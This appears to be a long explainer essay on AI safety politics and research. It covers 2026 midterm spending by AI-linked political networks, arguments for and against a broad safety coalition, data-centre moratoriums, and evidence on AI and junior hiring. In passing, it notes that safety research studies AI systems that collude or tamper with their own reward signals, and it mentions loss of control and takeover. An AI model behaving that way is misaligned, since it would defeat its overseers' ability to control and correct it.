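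The race also shows how closely "safety" money could be tied to one company. About $16 million of the spending for Bores came from two committees, one with indirect funding from Anthropic and the other funded by Chris Larsen. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) identifies Larsen as an Anthropic investor. A smaller committee, backed by AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety, spent $2.5 million. Voters could reasonably see the contest as a fight between two parts of the AI industry.

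NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future lost further funding from two donors despite its victory. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after objections from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The article also gives the networks' November results.

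| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63M | At least $54M |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races still uncalled |

The percentages are weak evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also did most of their work in the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. One exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost.

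Democrats won across the country that night, many after campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Candidates who wanted stricter AI rules may therefore have won because they were Democrats in a good year for the party, or because voters disliked nearby data centres, neither of which has much to do with Public First or warnings about extinction.

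The network did help some experienced legislators reach Congress, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI law. The Colorado law dealt with discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing. So a network that safety advocates fund has helped elect someone known for regulating AI discrimination, which the safety community usually leaves to others.

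Winning seats is only part of passing a law. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could also veto it. Opponents need to stop a bill at only one of these stages, which gives them a large advantage over its supporters. This advantage helped the states' defenders in 2025, when they needed only to remove one provision from a budget bill, but it will work against advocates of a federal safety law.

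## Would a broader coalition help or weaken the case for AI safety?

A broader coalition would probably help safety advocates block laws they oppose and pass simple rules, such as a duty to report accidents. It is less likely to win the precise international limits on AI development that many of them think necessary, because most people who might join are worried about other things. The evidence comes mainly from opinion polls, message tests and a few recent political fights in the United States.

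### What is the case for a coalition?

Alex McCoy builds support on the left for Humans First, a political advocacy group. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. In his view, safety advocates will never match the industry's money and political influence without powerful allies. Unions and parents' groups, for example, have members who can vote, lobby their representatives and fill a town hall.

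McCoy argues that investors and executives are seeking enormous power without any outside control, and he calls job losses, surveillance, data centres and harm to children "symptoms" of this single problem. He also thinks a movement should put the people AI harms most at its centre, because they "are going to fight the hardest". These people are rare in AI safety. Women, for example, hold few of the field's technical jobs, although a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, found that they were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

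John Sherman, the television producer who worked briefly for the Center for AI Safety, now runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains existential risk to the public. Extinction is his main concern, but he thinks campaigners must "take side roads" to reach the subject. With a family in Ohio, he might start with the father's worries about AI at his office, the teenager's hours on ChatGPT, and the data centre a company is building behind the local school. Sherman wants people like these to talk to their neighbours about AI, and hopes public anger will make unsafe AI bad for business.

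McCoy's diagnosis fits some dangers better than others. If the problem is that a few executives have too much power, a union and a safety researcher can both support laws that limit it. But a publicly owned laboratory with excellent democratic oversight could still build a machine that nobody could control. A reader of Transformer similarly objected that loss of control means an AI system acting against its overseers and isn't an extension of job losses. So coalition members could share opponents but want different laws.

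In *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, McCoy and Sherman claim that almost no major AI safety organisation has done any coalition-building or activism. This is too strong, given the alliances that backed California's SB 1047 and opposed the federal ban on state AI laws. But those alliances mostly joined organisations over one bill, whereas McCoy and Sherman want a lasting movement that includes ordinary people.

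### Why does Anton Leicht oppose a movement?

Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good, even for people who care only about catastrophe. He expected it to recruit people through their worries about jobs, inequality and the environment, since complicated arguments about loss of control had never attracted a large following. Those worries are easier to campaign on, so they could become the movement's main focus.

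He also thinks AI safety is a poor fit for a movement because its policy demands have to keep changing. A campaign organised around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand, and members often treat a change of demand as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but AI safety campaigners have no similar way to tell whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

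Leicht's main example of a movement that couldn't change its aim is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy and then struggled to transfer their support to another. The example was stronger in the years just after the referendum. Many of the same voters have since backed Nigel Farage's Reform UK, which campaigns mainly on immigration, so a movement can sometimes change its demands if it keeps its leader and general mood.

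Leicht also worries about credibility. Legislators pay attention to angry voters partly because they take them as a sign of wider opinion. If they learn that a few wealthy donors organised the anger, they may dismiss it as "astroturf", or fake grassroots support, along with the anger of people who needed no encouragement. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* has since accused effective altruists of founding McCoy's group, Humans First, to infiltrate the political right and then hiding their role. This is the kind of attack Leicht expected, though the article is openly hostile and doesn't show that any legislator changed their mind.

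Research on protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate groups by making them look reasonable, provided the public can tell the two apart. Leicht doubts that the public could do this in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. A protester's worst remark could then damage a researcher who had spent years earning officials' trust.

In his later essay *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht argues that once an issue becomes prominent, politicians fit it into fights they were already having. If unemployment rises for reasons unrelated to AI, voters may blame AI anyway. He concedes that some policies need strong public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs. But he wants officials and experts to settle the rules for advanced AI more quietly, since he thinks slightly flawed rules could be worse than none. For example, a badly designed law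 might lead companies to keep their most powerful models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them.

He acknowledges that this delays the public's say, but answers that elected representatives deserve a chance to find a solution before voters judge it. This is reasonable if officials use the time well, but less convincing if companies use it to block every serious proposal.

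### Does a broad alliance tie its members' hands?

Joining a coalition can require concessions, as a draft federal law from the summer of 2026 shows. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, in *The Flood*, it would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, made them easier to enforce, and given the government's AI testing centre more money and authority. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

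Prominent safety groups rejected the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the override to civil-rights violations and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht says the advertisements left out what the bill would do for safety. He thinks the groups had little choice by then, because their allies from the 2025 fight over state laws, including unions and child-safety campaigners, would never have traded those laws for rules about catastrophic risk.

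The episode is good evidence that an alliance makes some deals harder, but weaker evidence that safety advocates lost anything. Leicht admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway. Safety groups also had their own reasons to protect state laws, because they had helped pass two of the strongest. And they may get a better offer later because they showed they could stop this one. How much they lost depends on whether a better offer comes before developers build the systems they fear.

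Leicht instead proposes narrower groups, each speaking for people it really represents. He praises Encode, the youth group, for combining its work on AI with laws against child sexual abuse material. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he imagines some safety advocates making a tough-on-crime argument about security while others ally with unions. Leicht and McCoy both want workers and parents to campaign on AI, but disagree mainly about whether everyone should belong to one movement. Separate groups would limit the damage from one group's mistakes, but they would still be suspected of astroturfing if the same few donors paid for all of them.

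### What if the warnings are sincere but wrong?

In an October 2026 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, say that warnings about existential risk are "sincere but simply wrong" and harm AI safety. However, they agree with the safety community that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is pandemics. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments have never implemented most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

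They think the neglect is worse in cybersecurity, where few people model a catastrophe. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has said losses from a cyberattack could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb. They also worry about gradual harms. For example, people who get their news from a chatbot click through to newspapers less often, which speeds up the decline of journalism.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI amplifies these dangers. If a model makes it easier to create a virus, they don't want governments to treat this mainly as an alignment problem. Their approach suggests a different coalition, in which safety advocates work with public-health officials and security engineers who may not believe in superintelligence. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) similarly argues that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would make alliances easier, because experts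 in software security and ethics would see that others valued their knowledge. A coalition like this would bring expertise to the case for AI safety, but it would not bring many voters.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two events of 2026 to show that existential warnings distort public debate. The news that swarms of AI agents had carried out real hacks made only a few headlines. Jacob Coxon's resignation and prediction of extinction then received far more attention. They say this is because hacks are common and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction frightens everyone.

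This comparison shows which story attracts more attention, but not that one took attention from the other, since the hacks had received little before Coxon resigned. His warning may even have drawn attention back to them. Texas Public Radio, for example, explained the attack on Hugging Face in a guide to the debate that began with his resignation. The history of pandemics is also a problem for their argument, because 11 panels of sober, evidence-based warnings achieved very little. A better argument would be that fear of extinction leads governments to choose the wrong remedies, such as paying for alignment research when they need vaccine factories. Whether these are the wrong remedies depends largely on how likely a loss of control is, and the two sides disagree about that.

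### Do people who worry about AI act on it?

Polls show widespread dislike of AI. According to Transformer, an NBC News poll in early 2026 found that American voters had a lower net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports that 74% of Pennsylvania voters in a July Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data centre in their own community, with agreement across Republicans, Democrats and independents.

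But Narayanan and Kapoor report that only about half a percent of Americans choose AI or advances in technology when Gallup asks them to name the country's most important issue. They describe this as high concern with low salience, meaning that many people say they are worried when a pollster asks about AI but few rank it above other issues. They suspect that most of the half a percent are thinking of something like a local data centre.

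The half-percent figure probably understates AI's political importance. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may answer "unemployment", and people can care a lot about an issue without ranking it first. AI's importance to voters may also be rising. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a LessWrong post, cites research by the polling firm Blue Rose that found AI growing in salience faster than any other issue. However, an issue that starts near zero can grow fast and still affect few votes.

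Several studies have tested which messages persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages about AI's risks on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaign organisations ran this study, and its results support the kind of public campaign they favour, so independent tests are more convincing.

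Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial with 3,467 British adults and reported it in March 2026. It randomly assigned participants to read about different harms and measured how willing they were to act, using an index on which the most motivating harm scored 100.

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
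| Human extinction | 14 |

Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured action as well as opinion. But signing a petition takes a few seconds, and the scores only compare the harms with one another. They don't measure how many people would come to a meeting or change their vote.

Another set of experiments gives coalition-builders more reason to worry. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political narratives about AI's economic effects in several countries. The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction, but made them less likely to take political action or support extreme petitions. This suggests that a politician's story about automation may win workers' agreement without getting them to act. The result is compatible with the British trial, because a message about jobs could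 do better than one about extinction and still leave people less active than before.

### Does a popular message lead to a useful law?

Advocates of a coalition often move from "people respond to this message" to "this coalition can win the policy we need". For that to be true, four things have to happen:

1. People agree with the message.
2. Enough of them care about it to vote, protest or put pressure on a politician.
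3. Legislators respond by passing a law.
4. The law reduces the danger that safety advocates are worried about.

Most polls measure only whether people agree, and the experiments on political action have had mixed results. Legislators, mainly local ones, have responded to campaigns against data centres, so those campaigns are a good test of whether a popular cause also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

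In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before*, a critical opinion piece, says it would stop all new construction above 20 megawatts. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* lists what Congress would have to pass before building could resume:

- government review of AI products before release;
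- policies to prevent job losses;
- protection against higher electricity bills;
- a community veto over data centres;
- a ban on subsidies for them;
- requirements to use union labour.

Nearly everyone in McCoy's imagined coalition would get something from this list. But the conditions might never become law, so the effects of the building freeze alone also matter.

| Concern | What a freeze would do | What it would leave untouched |
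|---|---|---|
| Electricity, water and land | Prevent new demands on them and give communities time to negotiate | Data centres already running |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | Slow the growth of computing power in the United States | Training in existing data centres, better algorithms, and development abroad |
| Jobs | Perhaps delay some automation | Employers' use of current models |
| Children's use of chatbots | Very little | The design of current products |
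| Surveillance and discrimination | Very little | Current use by police, landlords and employers |
| Concentration of power | Limit the largest companies' expansion | Their existing data centres, which new rivals could no longer match |

The freeze would do most for people who live near a proposed site. It would affect advanced AI only indirectly, and might even protect the companies that already have the most computing power. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support local campaigns but worry that the attention to data centres hides this concentration of power. (Nathan Sanders, the second author, is a data scientist and not the senator.)

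People on the left also disagree about the idea. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) welcomes the local protests as the start of a working-class movement that includes conservative farmers and suburban homeowners. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), a reply in the same magazine, argues that blocking construction is a shortcut that won't give the public control over how AI develops.

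### Would a flawed moratorium be better than nothing?

Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), argues that a broader coalition would make things worse. If only the United States stopped building, he expects money and researchers to move elsewhere, perhaps to countries where voters have less influence. Preventing this would require an enforceable international treaty, which would take years to negotiate. Politicians facing an election would be tempted to pass the easy domestic part and put off the treaty. Unions and environmental groups have larger constituencies than safety advocates, so they would also win most arguments over the details.

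Local moratoriums have already had this kind of problem. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. AI Now, which studies the social effects of AI, concludes that the moratorium should be national. Leicht argues that a national moratorium would fail in the same way, with projects moving abroad.

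*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* points out that the bill does address other countries. It would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to any country without laws protecting people from AI's dangers, including existential risks. Leicht had already mentioned these controls but thought them inadequate because supply chains could move over time and other countries already have some computing power. Even so, the clause shows that a bill with broad support on the left can include a provision aimed at preventing catastrophe.

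The post's main reply is that a pause gives people time to solve problems, and that even a partial slowdown may be worth having for someone who expects extinction otherwise. It also questions whether safety advocates could be strong enough to popularise a pause but too weak to influence its terms. Leicht answered that this is quite possible, because it takes much less power to damage your own cause than to steer a large movement towards a complicated treaty. That seems right as a general point about politics, but it doesn't show how much a particular moratorium would slow AI. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* is sympathetic to Leicht's concerns but doubts that a temporary moratorium would slow AI meaningfully. If so, the likely harm from moving development abroad would also be small, and the main harm would be political.

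Leicht also argued that the bill wouldn't help moderates. Two moderate Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked it almost at once. Several governors have since adopted milder measures against data centres. New York paused for up to a year state environmental permits for sites using at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. Texas's Republican governor ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections until the state finished an audit, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor offered faster permits to developers who met certain standards.

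These measures count against the claim that no moderate politician would take up a softer version, though angry residents may have influenced the governors more than Sanders's bill did. The measures do support Leicht's other prediction, that moderates would respond to popular grievances and ignore catastrophic risk. A pause in environmental permits does little to stop a company from training a dangerous model in a data centre it already owns.

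### Would a coalition make AI safety a partisan issue?

If voters came to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, Republicans might oppose it out of party loyalty. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a left-wing post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a comparison with the struggle over climate change, in which experts and campaigners faced governments and corporations and made slow progress at best. One reader warned Transformer that a purely left-wing movement won't move a right-wing administration. He cited Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land, where he thought opposition from President Trump's own supporters had been crucial.

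AI doesn't yet divide Americans neatly by party. Texas Public Radio describes a "populist right" that distrusts the technology companies Trump has allied himself with, and Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind Sanders's bill. But turning against AI companies is harder for Republicans because, as Leicht explains in *AI & Jobs*, it could break up the party's alliance with technology investors and cost it donations.

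Support from the populist wings of both parties may also help less than it seems to. Leicht notes that ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit-card interest, have rarely become law. A federal law would need votes from moderates, many of whom would be wary of a proposal that both populist wings liked. This matters less when the coalition only wants to block legislation, since its members can vote no for different reasons.

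Avoiding the left would also have drawbacks. A reply to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that safety-minded people who were "allergic to the left" joined AI companies and helped them race, and that they might otherwise have been more suspicious of the profit motive. No one can know what they would have done. Keeping quiet doesn't guarantee that safety advocates will be seen as neutral either, since members of the Trump administration were attacking them as effective altruists when the community had no mass movement. The best protection is probably for conservative and left-wing groups to campaign separately for the same measure, without either having to accept the other's whole programme.

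### What would a coalition require?

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, communities fighting data centres and researchers writing about superintelligence. One suggestion in the article is that the groups meet regularly until they find a common aim, though many people doubt that they could. At a minimum, they would need three things:

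- Demands that serve several members directly. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, could cover both a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm themselves and a model that broke into another company's computers. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help employees who report either.
- Shared control. If safety advocates choose every policy and use parents or workers only as a crowd, those allies will have good reason to leave. The advocates would have to let other groups lead some campaigns and sometimes put extinction second.
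- Limits agreed in advance. Members should know which deals would break the alliance, such as giving up state child-safety laws in exchange for rules on advanced models, and which issues each group can pursue alone. They would also need to reject violence and to say publicly who funds them.

Sharing control is hardest for people who think extinction matters far more than anything else. In a dispute over a bill's final text, a union might accept weaker testing of advanced models to get stronger protection against layoffs. Safety advocates can reduce this risk by joining alliances for one bill at a time and by writing the provisions they care about before negotiations begin. They could also keep technical work on testing and treaties in separate organisations, so researchers don't have to defend every demand the coalition makes.

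## What would serious work on systemic harms require of researchers and funders?

Serious work on systemic harms would require records of how people use AI after its release, researchers trained in subjects such as economics, and funders willing to pay for years of observation. Closer cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics would meet only some of these needs, because neither field has the data or the training to explain how AI is affecting a labour market. Even economists with that training still disagree about AI's effect on entry-level jobs.

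### Which problems could safety and ethics researchers share?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that "bridging" the two fields could mean bringing the communities together, reconciling their moral and political views, or working on the same problems. They recommend working on the same problems, and leave open whether the other two are possible or desirable. A bridging problem is one that both fields have reason to solve and that requires knowledge from both. For example, researchers from the two fields could design a better test of AI models together even if they disagree completely about extinction risk.

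Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the risks and remedies in papers from both fields. They found that the fields share several concerns but approach them differently.

| Shared concern | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Does the explanation help people affected by an automated decision? | What is happening inside the model, and can people monitor and control it? |
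| Reproducibility and benchmarks | Do the tests measure fair outcomes? | Do the tests measure reliability and dangerous capabilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is accountable for harm? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |

Other concerns appear almost entirely in one field or the other. Ethics researchers study worker-management software and people's inability to appeal automated decisions, while safety researchers study AI systems that improve themselves, collude or tamper with their own reward signals. Safety papers almost never use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help design or assess it.

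Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend five areas for joint work:

- working out what tests of AI systems can and can't establish;
- studying how safeguards interfere with one another, since some ways of reducing toxic language make models less fair to marginalised groups;
- combining research on the misuse of openly released models with research on who controls AI and who can afford it;
- studying how groups of AI systems could fail together even if each is safe alone;
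- bringing public oversight into research on competition between developers.

Of the five areas, work on groups of AI systems comes closest to systemic harm and is also the rarest. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with or integrated the other field's concerns dealt with it. None of the five areas is directly about employment. Joint work would therefore improve the testing and oversight of AI systems but leave many systemic harms to economists and other social scientists.

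The recommendations are tentative because they rest on a language model's sorting of papers into themes, which nobody checked against an independent reading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical safety", an attempt to bring social science into safety research, because its meaning is still unclear. They accept that bridging the fields could sometimes weaken a good proposal. For example, if ethics researchers think the police shouldn't use facial recognition at all, a joint project to make it more reliable could undermine their case. Independent communities are also less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, so funders could pay for joint projects on particular problems without asking the fields to merge.

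### Why can't testing before release reveal systemic harms?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 firms each hire ten school-leavers a year. They all adopt an AI system that works perfectly, and each firm then hires nine. There are now 100,000 fewer jobs for school-leavers each year, although no firm has dismissed anyone. Nobody could have found this by testing the model beforehand, because the harm comes from decisions the firms hadn't yet made. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the general point that testing before release can catch some failures but can't fully anticipate what happens in complex social settings.

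*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes three kinds of information that people can collect after release. The examples here are about hiring software:

- Data on where organisations use a model could show that a recruitment company had built it into its product.
- Data on how people use that product could show that employers let it reject applicants automatically.
- Data on incidents and wider effects could show that older applicants had stopped getting interviews.

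Researchers need to connect all three, because usage records don't show what happened to the applicants, and a fall in interviews could have several causes. Field studies can help establish the cause by comparing offices that adopt a tool with similar offices that don't. But these studies take months, and the developer may change the model before a study ends.

The people affected can also report harms themselves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that would let the public report problems with an AI product and let evaluators combine the reports to look for patterns. An applicant can't tell from one rejection whether the software discriminates by age, but several hundred similar reports might reveal a pattern of discrimination. The public could also report harms that developers hadn't thought to test for.

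People who complain aren't a random sample of users. Evaluators also need to know how many people used the product, since 100 complaints would mean much more among 1,000 users than among ten million. And people can only report harms they notice. A school-leaver can't know that a company would have advertised another job if it hadn't bought an AI system.

### What can AI borrow from aviation and drug safety?

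Kasirzadeh suggests copying the institutions that certify aircraft and monitor medicines after approval. She proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, with standard categories for their causes. She also wants interdisciplinary bodies to audit models, repeat other researchers' experiments and publish warnings, as drug-safety committees do.

This approach suits faults in particular products. If a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices in time, a report could warn other hospitals. US pilots have good reason to report near misses, because NASA rather than the aviation regulator collects the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies might need similar protection, and legislators would have to decide how far it should shield them from customers' lawsuits.

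The analogy works less well for systemic harms, for four reasons:

- A plane crash happens at a known time and place, but a slow fall in hiring may involve no incident that anyone could report.
- Drug companies compare patients who take a new medicine with patients who don't. If most of an economy adopts AI, researchers may have no unaffected group for comparison.
- An approved medicine stays the same, while developers change their models often and customers use each one for thousands of purposes.
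- Everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but automation that costs a clerk their job may also make a service cheaper. Safety engineers have no special authority to decide whether that is acceptable.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always developed gradually. She gives the example of early aircraft inspections, which grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. Her argument is good for slow harms but weak for a sudden AI takeover.

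### Is AI taking entry-level jobs?

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of people's economic independence and control over their working lives. They also connect this loss to catastrophe, citing the arguments about gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk. They recommend retraining, stronger unemployment insurance, a role for workers in lobbying, and payments to artists whose work developers use as training data.

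These are mostly proposals for governments, and they offer safety researchers little guidance on how to find out whether AI is displacing workers. Hazra and colleagues cite a study that found a 21% fall in online freelance job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers are easy to replace, however, so the finding may not apply to ordinary employees.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses much better data, from a payroll company's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. If their employment in the exposed groups had grown as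 fast as in the others, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, which is 19% lower and is the gap the researchers report.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of these jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement and no comparable gap for older workers. Employers mainly hired fewer young people and didn't dismiss more of them.

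Interest rates, which economists at Google blamed for the decline (Fortune, 2026), peaked well before July 2025, yet the gap has grown from 15% to 19% since then. Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so employers prefer experienced staff. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

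The effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring are hard to separate because most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler found that each factor, studied alone, predicted a similar fall in the junior share of new hires. When they studied the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

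Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. An article in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, points out that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread widely. In a study described by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations on their own data. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that have been in the records since 2018.

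| Differences between occupations that the researchers adjusted for | Growth in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

In these data, remote work alone explains little of the gap, but education explains about half. That could mean something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. But AI may be especially good at reproducing the knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The last figure is uncertain too, since its margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3.

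The payroll company's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points among these firms but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize their findings in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), where they call the results descriptive and say they can't yet establish how much AI contributed.

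Even with Lambert and Schindler's method, exposure to AI predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires in the payroll records. The disagreement therefore probably comes largely from the data. Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and classified people mainly by job title, while the payroll records give workers' ages.

Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work turned routine office work into separate digital tasks, making that work easier to automate. AI is a plausible cause of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody has yet shown that it is the main one.

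### Who could supply the missing evidence?

Both teams measured how much AI could affect each occupation, because they had no large record of which employers used AI. With such a record, economists could compare four kinds of employer. The table shows what each explanation predicts for junior hiring.

| Employer | AI is the cause | Remote work is the cause | AI replaces work that had already become remote |
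|---|---|---|---|
| Office-based, doesn't use AI | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Office-based, uses AI | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Remote, doesn't use AI | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Remote, uses AI | Falls | Falls | Falls |

This comparison could still mislead, since an employer that already planned to hire fewer beginners might buy AI for that reason. Large employers could help by introducing a tool in some randomly chosen offices before others.

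Economists, safety researchers and companies would each have to contribute something:

- Economists would need to link the date each employer adopted AI to its hiring records and remote-work policy, and check the results against national surveys.
- Safety researchers could supply dated records of which tasks models could complete reliably without supervision. The exposure ratings in both studies date from the GPT-4 era, so they may miss jobs that newer systems can do.
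- AI companies would need to share how customers in different occupations use their models, in a form that protects private conversations. Employers would need to share their hiring records.

Young workers should also help decide what to measure. A graduate who has a job but gets no training from senior colleagues appears as employed in payroll records but may struggle to advance later. Unions and professional bodies could help researchers find out whether this is happening.

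The right policy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve most of the problems that remote work creates for beginners, but that governments would need more dramatic measures if AI were the main cause. Those might include paying employers to take on trainees or supporting people whose careers never start. Governments could subsidise some apprenticeships before researchers settle the question, since training would probably help either way. But if AI keeps getting cheaper and better, persuading employers to hire beginners could become very expensive.

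### What have existing programmes achieved?

Anthropic already publishes some of this information in its Economic Index, which estimates how people use Claude for different tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it as an assistant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell more in occupations with more automation, but didn't fall consistently in those with more use of AI as an assistant. Explanations based only on remote work or interest rates wouldn't naturally predict this difference.

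The index is an unusually useful company programme, but it covers only Claude and doesn't identify users' employers. Claude also classifies the data, and Anthropic decides what to publish. Outside researchers do more of the continuous monitoring. For example, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes updates to the payroll findings.

Britain has tried paying for research directly. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute argued that AI's risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as the model itself, and planned about 20 exploratory grants, with larger ones to follow. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects, and gave financial markets, health care and transport as examples of affected systems. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from a Cambridge University research centre,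 gave the length of the grants as 12 months, which is long enough for a pilot study but too short to follow people's careers.

The 20 grants were worth at most £4 million in total. The first round of the institute's Alignment Project gave £27 million to 60 projects (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI and other companies contributed to that fund, so the difference partly reflects what companies wanted to support.

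The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring the two research communities together. A committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell began setting it up in May 2024, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group whose director sits on the association's council. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended IASEAI's second conference, in Paris in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

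The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference lists 58 items from July 2026, including a study of which tasks people want robots to automate and another on protecting privacy in language models. This variety is encouraging, but people can attend the same conference without working together. Counting the papers with authors from both AI safety and systemic harms research would be a simple way to check whether the two fields collaborate.

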